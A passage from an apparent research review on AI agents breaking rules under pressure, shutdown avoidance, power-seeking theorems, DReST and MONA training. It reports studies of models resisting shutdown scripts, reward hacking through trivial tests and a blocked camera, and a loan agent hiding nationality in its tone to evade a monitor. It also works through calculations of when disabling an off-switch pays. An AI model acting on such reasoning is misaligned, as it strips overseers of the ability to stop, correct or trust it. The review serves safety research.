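The main experiment used 1,000 tasks under low and high pressure. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, which cover travel planning, websites and software tools, and from 50 medical scenarios. Pressure could come from deadlines, tight budgets, failing tools or a user's appeals. Safety adherence is the average share of applicable rules that the agent follows at each step. Goal success means reaching the goal, even by breaking a rule. If no permitted solution exists, a justified refusal also counts as success.

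| Model | Safety adherence, low and high pressure | Goal success, low and high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426, 0.322 | 0.131, 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458, 0.328 | 0.122, 0.116 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431, 0.397 | 0.481, 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692, 0.468 | 0.663, 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711, 0.545 | 0.609, 0.690 |

Safety adherence fell for all five models. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety to achieve more. The results for GPT-4o, whose goal success rose by 8 points, fit this conclusion, and those for Llama 3 70B fit it to a small extent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in safety and also achieved its goals less often.

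They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because it helps agents justify breaking a rule. A judge model scored how far each agent's reasoning excused a violation, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o scored 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.4, and their safety fell the most. But Llama 3 70B scored 3.5 and its safety fell the least, while Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and its safety fell three times as much as Llama's. When GPT-4o was asked to review its plan for violations, its safety fell only slightly more, by 0.180 instead of 0.166. With only five models and such small differences, the evidence for the claim is weak.

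Jiang and Tang's remedy, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and reports of failed attempts from reaching the part of the agent that plans. It raised safety adherence under high pressure from 0.468 to 0.558 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.545 to 0.561 for GPT-4o and from 0.328 to 0.354 for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions worked better for Qwen3-32B, raising its score to 0.409, but slightly lowered GPT-4o's score.

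Isolation is also difficult in practice. A planner can't warn the user that the plan is impossible unless its input includes the fact that the last train arrives too late. Developers would have to remove the emotional wording and keep the facts, which is harder if a single model does all the planning and acting.

### Breaking rules that nobody asked the agent to break

An agent can also break a rule without any urgent message, because the rule keeps it from reaching its target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested this in simulated economic roles such as managing investments or setting wages. The pressure came from a performance target, not a deadline, but the deadline studies could copy the experiment's control.

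The benchmark has 828 cases. In 258 of them, the agent receives only a goal, such as a target return, and nobody asks it to break a rule. Across eight models, between 10.1% and 29.5% of the actions in these cases were violations. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action, so they are not the share of all cases that involved a violation.

In some investment cases, agents had to keep their holdings of a risky asset below a legal limit. When a user asked them to exceed it, none of the eight models did. When they had only a return target to meet, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions. Evaluators who tested only whether agents refuse bad requests would have found no violations of this limit by either model.

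Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods. In one version the target became harder every ten periods, while in the control it stayed at its initial level. Both versions are the same length, so length alone can't explain differences between them.

In the investment task, no agent broke the limit in the first ten periods. The average violation rate was 87.5% in the next ten and 84.0% in the last ten. In the wage task, the final target was a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages in at least some periods, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. The violation rate stayed at zero in both controls.

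Ling and colleagues attribute the violations to the target rather than the difficulty of the task. The control supports this, but violations appeared only once no legal action could meet the target, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a demanding target from that of an impossible one. A target that was hard but achievable within the rules would test whether pressure alone is enough to cause violations.

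The same design would work for deadlines. Evaluators could run two groups of agents for the same number of steps and tighten the deadline for only one group. If they did this once with a working safe tool and once with a broken one, they could also measure how much of the effect depends on the deadlock.

### Realism and test recognition

These scenarios seem contrived, since few companies would give an agent a forbidden tool that instantly completes its task alongside a permitted one that never works. Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers check whether the roles, tasks, tools and consequences made sense, and removed the scenarios that reviewers flagged as incoherent. The review didn't establish how often an agent would face such a choice, so the results are better suited to comparing models under stress than to predicting how often agents will break rules at work.

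Sehwag and colleagues also reject a comparison with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The messages in their study are fixed in advance, don't adapt to the agent's answers, and describe ordinary conditions such as deadlines and shortages. The distinction is reasonable, but a series of twelve messages that escalates whenever the agent declines still applies more pressure than most workplaces do.

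Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the violations. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases.

The agents may have recognised that they were in a test, which could bias the results in either direction. An agent might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or use the harmful tool because it believes its actions have no real consequences. The reduced-oversight messages in PropensityBench don't settle this, because they change what the agent reads about monitoring within the scenario, not whether it believes the scenario is real.

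When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings in the instructions unchanged, o4-mini's use of them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, averaged over all six kinds of pressure. They see this as a sign of shallow safety training. But an alarming name might also reveal that the scenario is a safety test, and evaluators can't separate the two explanations with this experiment alone. They could compare runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, or embed the same choice in records of real work.

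### Do language models prefer sooner rewards?

An agent that takes shortcuts under a deadline may be following an instruction to hurry rather than showing impatience. Impatience, meaning a preference for sooner rewards, would have to appear without such an instruction and stay roughly the same across tasks and wordings.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2025) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a larger reward. Over 19 minutes, language-model agents chose each minute whether to eat or keep waiting. They waited until the end in 75.9% of the 19,200 runs and ate at the start in 12.5%.

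The agents' choices depended heavily on the role in the prompt. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. If the adult had a 0.1% chance of eating each minute, the child's chance would be about 6.2%. At those rates, about 2% of adults and 70% of children would eat within 19 minutes. Agents playing characters who craved the treat also ate far more often than those playing characters who were neutral about it. When the experimenters removed both age and craving from the prompts, nearly all agents waited.

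The average of 75.9% therefore reflects the mix of roles more than the patience of the models. Without a role, the agents looked very patient, but waiting is the well-known right answer in this experiment, so a model may have learned it from its training text without having any general preference about time.

No constant discount factor explains why about 11.6% of the agents in these runs started waiting and then ate before the wait was over. Suppose the reward doubles after 19 minutes, as from one treat to two. Waiting is then worthwhile if γ¹⁹ is greater than 1/2, which requires a γ above 0.964 per minute. After ten minutes, only nine remain, and waiting requires a γ above 0.926. An agent that knows the length of the wait and chooses to start waiting should therefore never give up partway. The agents that did may have been acting out a child's failing self-control, or the randomness in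 a model's output may have produced a different choice at some point.

### Inferring a discount factor from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists can sometimes infer an agent's discount factor, γ, from its choices. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, begins with an agent that chooses between two routes. One gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other gives nothing immediately and then 1 at every later step, which is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). The two routes are worth the same when γ = 1/2, so an agent that takes the immediate reward has γ ≤ 1/2, and one that waits has γ ≥ 1/2.

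An agent's complete policy, like a single choice, narrows its discount factor γ only to a range. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use Smallwood's result that the values of γ from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The policies for neighbouring intervals differ in only one state. In an example with four states and two actions, the best policy changes at γ ≈ 0.38 and again at γ ≈ 0.91. If an agent follows the policy that is best between these points, its γ lies between them, and watching it longer in the same environment will not narrow the range.

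To find such a range, the algorithm changes the agent's action in one state at a time and solves for the values of γ at which the old and new policies have equal value. It then checks in which intervals between these values the agent's policy is best. With four states and two actions, there are 16 possible policies, but the algorithm needs to compare the agent's policy with only four others.

Inferring an agent's γ from its behavior is unreliable if the agent is slightly imperfect. In the same example, the policy that is optimal for every γ above 0.91 is within 0.1 of optimal for every γ above 0.09, so an observer who allows for small mistakes learns almost nothing about the agent's γ.

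The method also assumes that the observer knows the rewards and the agent's complete policy, but an observer of a language model knows neither. Suppose a model takes the fast route instead of the careful one. If it values only success and believes the stated success rates, its γ is below 0.989. But if it doubts that checking helps and expects both routes to succeed 80% of the time, it would choose the fast one at any γ below 1.

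Asking a model to choose between stated rewards avoids some of these problems. Suppose a model prefers 10 points now to 11 points after 10 steps, but prefers 12 points after 10 steps to 10 now. If it discounts exponentially, γ¹⁰ is between 10/12 and 10/11, so γ is between about 0.982 and 0.991. It should then refuse to wait 100 steps for less than 10 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 25.9 points instead of taking 10 now. If it would wait 100 steps for 20 points, no single γ fits its choices, though a hyperbolic discount might.

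Evaluators would need to present such choices many times, with different wordings, roles and units of time, because a model's answers vary. They would also need to compare the answers with what the model does in tasks where it has to take the extra steps, because a model can describe patient choices in a questionnaire and still stop early when it works as an agent.

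## How patience and episode length affect shutdown avoidance

An agent that gets more reward the longer it runs has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Whether the extra reward outweighs the effort of preventing shutdown depends on the discount factor and on how long the episode would last without a shutdown.

### A shutdown after ten steps

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and its operators will shut it down after 10 steps. It can prevent this by spending its first 5 steps disabling the switch, during which it earns nothing. With no episode limit, the two returns are

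$$\text{accept: } \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{prevent: } \frac{\gamma^{5}}{1-\gamma}$$

Preventing shutdown increases the agent's discounted return if γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ > 1, which is true for any γ above about 0.908. That threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of only about 11 steps.

Without discounting, if the episode limit is H steps, where H is at least 10, the agent receives a total reward of 10 by accepting the shutdown and H − 5 by preventing it. Preventing the shutdown therefore gives more reward only if the episode lasts more than 15 steps.

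| Episode limit | Accept the shutdown | Prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 10 | 7 |
| 15 steps | 10 | 10 |
| 20 steps | 10 | 15 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 95 |

An agent that maximises this total passes a 12-step test but resists shutdown in a 100-step run. The short test misses the problem only if the agent knows how short the test is. An agent that expects 100 steps starts disabling the switch immediately, and evaluators would see this even if they stopped the test at step 12.

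With both a discount factor γ and an episode limit of H steps, preventing shutdown gives a higher return if γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ > 1 + γᴴ. This requires γ to be above 0.945 for a 20-step episode and above 0.908 for a 100-step episode. An agent with γ = 0.93 would therefore accept shutdown in the shorter episode and resist it in the longer one.

In this example, shutdown only stops the agent from receiving further reward, as happens when a training algorithm treats an intervention as a termination. The example includes no separate penalty for shutdown.

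### The price a patient agent will pay

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether they are shut down. Interfering usually requires a sacrifice early and brings a benefit later, so an agent that gives more weight to later steps will give up more.

Suppose the agent in the example can prevent the shutdown by giving up some reward once, at the start, instead of going five steps without reward. Prevention adds all the rewards from step 10 onwards, which are worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ), so this is the most the agent will give up. This amount rises quickly as γ approaches 1.

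| γ | Highest price for preventing the shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 990 |

A longer episode has the same effect even without discounting. The most the agent would give up to avoid shutdown is 2 in a 12-step episode and 90 in a 100-step one.

Patience hardly matters if an agent can interfere with a shutdown button without losing reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that Thornley's first theorem covers this case. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what follows. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.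 In the ten-step example, an agent that can prevent the press without losing reward does better by preventing it at every γ above zero.

Patience also makes an agent useful on long tasks. But an agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) would give up as much as 990 units of reward to stay on. Developers could reduce this incentive by lowering γ or training the agent myopically, but the agent would then neglect the later stages of its work.

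### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The ten-step example assumes a particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what the best policy looks like for most rewards an agent might have. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, R(s) is its reward for the current state s, and V* is the highest return the agent could get from s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals, which doesn't have to involve control over people.

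For example, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so it collects the same reward forever, and its power there is 1/2. In a state where it can stay or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of the two states' rewards. Neither value depends on γ.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function they start with, at least as many of the rearranged versions support the claim as contradict it.

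Some of their results hold at every γ. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, the first action leads to at least as much power, and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a room, and from that room it can move on to any of three others. It can stay in any of the four rooms for good. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that shutting down is optimal works out at 0.5 − 0.3γ:

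| γ | Chance that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| 1 | 20% |

Patience changes the size of the tendency to avoid shutdown here, but not its direction. A completely myopic agent compares the shutdown state with only the first room, while a very patient agent compares it with all four rooms.

However, the result applies only if the options match exactly. If the agent had to leave the first room immediately, no run through the rooms would match the shutdown step by step. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are so symmetrical.

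Their results about shutdown in more ordinary environments are for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on the rewards it gets on the way there. Shutdown is one place to end up, and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, walking into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open.

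Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't prove that their claim about optimal policies avoiding shutdown also extends to γ slightly below 1, and leave that question to future work.

Their best-known claim, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1, is a conjecture. They also write that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. All of the theorems are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, so they don't cover language-model agents, which neither follow optimal policies nor act in such environments.

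### Goals that fit the training data

Training affects which goal an agent learns, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, rather than goals drawn at random from all possible rewards. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

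Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on into states it never saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards of these states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the data just as well.

In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, that reward must therefore be higher than the reward of any state the agent could visit often enough. If the shutdown reward is swapped with the reward of one such state, the agent does better by going to that state and collecting the high reward repeatedly. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so among goals that favour one or the other, at least n/(n+1) favour avoiding shutdown.

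The discount factor γ determines which states are suitable. The agent has to be able to return to a state often enough that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, this requires a γ above about 0.82 for a state 10 steps away and about 0.97 for one 100 steps away. If an agent can reach one such state 10 steps away and 98 others each 100 steps away, the theorem guarantees that it avoids shutdown under at least half of the goals at γ = 0.9, and under at least 99% at γ = 0.99.

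These percentages are predictions about a real agent only if every goal consistent with the agent's training is equally likely to result from it. Krakovna and Kramar list this as a simplifying assumption. Their other simplifying assumptions include that rewards are non-negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any familiar state.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

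Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if the theorems applied fully to real agents, they would not support the conclusion people draw from them, that advanced AI is likely to disempower humanity.

That conclusion requires agents to pursue a goal so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control. The theorems concern whether an agent would resist being switched off. They are a good answer to the objection that we could simply switch off a dangerous agent, but they give no reason to think that the agent is dangerous, since it might resist shutdown just to continue a routine task such as sorting invoices.

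The formal definition of power doesn't close the gap, because even an agent that wants to save the whales benefits from being well placed to achieve its goals. It also isn't enough that control over people would be useful to an agent. Money is useful to almost everyone, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

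One of Thorstad's objections is to counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with four rooms, a Dreamland of 99 states would contain the best place to end up for 96% of random reward functions at γ = 1. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, and the problem would have an easy solution. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then we can't predict much about what agents will do from the number of states, and the original argument loses its force too.

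The same goes for rearranged rewards. Most rearrangements of the values of someone who helps an old lady across the street would favour robbing, blackmailing or murdering her instead. But the person's decency isn't luck, because their upbringing did not pick their values at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad applies this to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

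The dispute depends on how much more likely training is to produce any given goal that favours shutdown than any given goal that avoids it. If it is w times as likely, the guaranteed share of avoidance falls from n/(n+1) to n/(n+w). With 99 suitable states (n = 99), the share is 99% for w = 1, 91% for w = 10 and 9% for w = 1,000. The theorem does not constrain w. Thorstad's examples suggest that w is large for models that generalise well and grows with the number of bad options.

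One reply from defenders of the theorems is that the ten-step example doesn't rely on counting. An agent that earns 1 per step for its work and nothing for counting sheep will avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown. This answers the Dreamland objection, but it assumes what the agent values, and Thorstad argues that someone has to defend such assumptions.

Patience may make an agent more willing to harm people to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can prevent its shutdown only by hurting someone, and its reward includes a one-off penalty of 100 for doing so. At γ = 0.99, it would accept a penalty of at most 90 to avoid shutdown, so it is deterred. At γ = 0.999, it would accept up to 990, so it would hurt the person. A patient agent can therefore care about people to some extent and still do them serious harm, because with enough patience its future reward outweighs any fixed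 penalty. But if the reward also counts the harm at every later step, patience increases both the total penalty and the value of avoiding shutdown, so it no longer favours resistance.

Thorstad also points out that a shutdown request carries information, since people rarely make one without a reason. Suppose the request convinces the agent that each further step has a 10% chance of doing damage worth −10. The expected reward per step falls from 1 to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and the agent now prefers to shut down at every γ. The request has this effect only if the agent's reward includes the damage. An agent with the wrong goal might understand why people want it off and still keep running.

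Thorstad seems right on the main point, which is that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity is a conjecture in the original paper and the later theorem doesn't prove it. Even without that step, developers have reason to worry about shutdown avoidance, because switching an agent off is the usual remedy when it does something wrong. An agent that only sorts invoices is still a problem if it sorts them incorrectly and can't be stopped.

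### Training agents to be neutral about episode length

Thornley's proposed solution tries to remove the agent's preference between shorter and longer runs without changing its patience. The agent should still prefer good work to bad work when runs are the same length. If it can choose the length freely, it should pick one at random and then do the best it can in that time.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents for this with a reward called DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in identical environments. If it scores c points in run i, its reward is

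$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

The fraction c/m is the agent's score divided by the highest score possible for a run of the length it chose, so the agent doesn't get a larger reward for a long run just because more points are available. In the other factor, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The more often the agent has chosen a length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again.

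This discount applies to repetition rather than time. With λ = 0.9, two possible lengths and perfect performance, an agent that picks the same length in all 32 runs earns a total reward of about 15.9. An agent that chooses between the lengths at random with equal probability each time earns about 32.7 on average. Because the runs look identical to the agent, it can't alternate between lengths and has to randomise.

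How would such an agent behave in the ten-step example? If the shutdown is certain and prevention always works, the agent is choosing between a short run and a long one, and the training target is to choose at random. It would disable the switch half the time. The protection depends on uncertainty. Suppose the shutdown has a 5% chance of failing on its own, the attempt to prevent it also has a 5% chance of failing, and a run without a shutdown lasts 100 steps:

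| | Reward if the run lasts 10 steps | Reward if it lasts 100 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 (95% chance) | 100 (5%) | 14.5 |
| Disable the switch | 5 (5%) | 95 (95%) | 90.5 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because doing so gives a higher average. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each length, finds that disabling the switch leaves it 5 worse off at either length, and leaves the switch alone. Thornley proves that this neutrality follows from the preferences he wants to train, given some further conditions. The argument depends on the assumption that agents in real use are rarely certain when they will be shut down.

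The first experiments used simple agents that collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed the shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins well at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. The table gives results from the paper's October 2026 version, on grids that the agents had not seen in training. Neutrality runs from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for one that picks either of two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

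| Training algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The agents trained with DReST were more useful on new grids but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

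Thorstad objects that agents with the same score on this measure of usefulness can collect very different numbers of coins. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, yet both have a perfect usefulness score of 1. The gap in coins grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They reply that a neutral agent should still work well where it can't choose its run length freely, but they have not yet tested this.

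### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained four language models with DReST, using written choices about when to be shut down and how well to do a task. They found that the order of the options partly explained their results, so for the October update they reran the experiments with larger models and randomised the order.

A separate test measured whether the models would give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. In one case, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work scores 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance of a late one, where its work scores 9. It can write a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75% but lowers its score by 2 points either way. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its score writes it, and a neutral one doesn't. The table shows how often the models chose to give up points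 after training with an ordinary reward and with DReST. The last two columns cover cases where doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

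DReST moved all four models closer to neutrality by reducing how often they chose to pay, but in the main test each still did so in about two thirds of its answers or more.

Two results suggest that training models to choose at random with DReST did more than make all of their answers more random, which would also pull a rate of 87% towards 50%. On the control questions, where paying would have lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, the trained models still refused to pay in 92% to 97% of answers. Two models' rates also fell below 50% in the small-gain cases, which added randomness alone could not cause. However, Cullen and colleagues designed the small-gain test after noticing that the effect was largest when gains were small, and they had no equally random model for comparison.

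The models in these tests only state a choice about a hypothetical shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models an actual series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

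Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in this experiment and that the models had been told to finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply, so much of the resistance was probably due to confusion about conflicting instructions.

None of these results tests the role of γ. A language model has no discount factor when it acts, so evaluators could only try to infer one from its choices. In the case with the script, the late shutdown comes 50,000 steps after the early one. If the score arrives at shutdown, an agent that discounts time would write the script only if γ⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ exceeds about 0.81, which requires γ above 0.999996 per step. But the prompt gives no reason to discount the later score, so a model that writes the script may just have compared the expected scores.

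Evaluators could test the prediction of the ten-step example without assigning a γ to the model. They would announce a shutdown and vary both the amount of work left after it and the number of steps needed to prevent it. If the example applies to language models, resistance should become more common as the remaining work grows and less common as prevention takes longer. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns existing agent runs into shutdown evaluations, may make such comparisons easier, because evaluators could place the shutdown notice early or late in the same run.

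## Training on short horizons as a safety measure

A patient agent can gain from resisting shutdown, so developers could try to make agents safer by training them to be less patient. Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate result, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up later consequences. The short horizon is the safeguard here, whereas developers who lower γ to stabilize training still want the agent to do well in the long run.

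Myopic training mainly targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, such as flattering a user who rates the answer. Others take several steps, each of which would be useless alone. For example, blocking a camera raises the reward only if the agent later does something the camera would have caught. Myopic training gives the agent no credit for later rewards when it blocks the camera, so the blocking isn't reinforced.

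Training on short horizons also gives no credit for useful preparation. In the earlier example of a machine that needs servicing, the service subtracts 1 point and adds 0.3 at every later step. An agent trained at γ = 0 never services the machine, so it misses a net gain of 13.7 points in a 50-step episode.

### How MONA assigns credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the protection and reduce the cost. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary training credits the action at step t with all later reward, while MONA credits it with the immediate reward r_t plus an overseer's approval a_t:

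$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

The agent first runs a whole episode as usual. An overseer, either a person or a model, scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing the action's outcome. The training algorithm then splits the episode into single steps and updates the agent on each one separately.

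In the machine example, the agent learns the service if the overseer's approval of it is more than 1. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those in which each step looks good to the overseer.

How much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer would probably not have approved Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. MONA prevents discoveries like this as well as harmful strategies that nobody understands.

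### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Two of these used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods received the same feedback, and each episode had two steps, each of which was a whole response.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. A judge model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The code's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests was weighted one-tenth as heavily as the reward for the code.

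Suppose the code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and that all the tests are correct. Leaving out the length penalty, the test-writing step gets this credit:

| Training method | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Given a sorting problem, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent submitted code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, MONA agents scored lower on the reward used in training but higher on a separate set of good tests.

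MONA gives thorough and trivial tests equal credit, so the thorough tests must have come from the model's existing habits. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer. Without that prompt, the model would have solved the problems too well for training to improve it.

In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

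The agent given ordinary training scored above this ceiling, and the MONA agent roughly reached it. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left very little to spare. These swaps greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's.

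The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model avoided mentioning nationality before this training began. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weak evidence that monitoring causes them.

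The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a limit of 50 steps. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. The agent can deliver both if it first pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view. This hack earns 1.85 points if it takes 15 steps, compared with 0.95 for delivering one box as intended in 5 steps.

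Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds an experiment in which the overseer is a trained classifier:

| Training | Blocked the camera and delivered both boxes | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

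The exact approval was based on the value of each position to an agent that already behaves as intended. A developer who could calculate those values would have little need for MONA. The learned approval is closer to practice, but the agent trained with it neither did the task as intended nor used the hack in about 88% of cases, so it may have avoided the hack only because it could do very little. It also trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the other two agents. Heath acknowledges both problems and notes that most of the results come from single runs. Longer training could produce a useful agent or bring the hack back.

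### Where the protection stops

MONA fails if the overseer bases its approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the outcome of that decision served as approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Asking better forecasters could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the signal hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why it worked.

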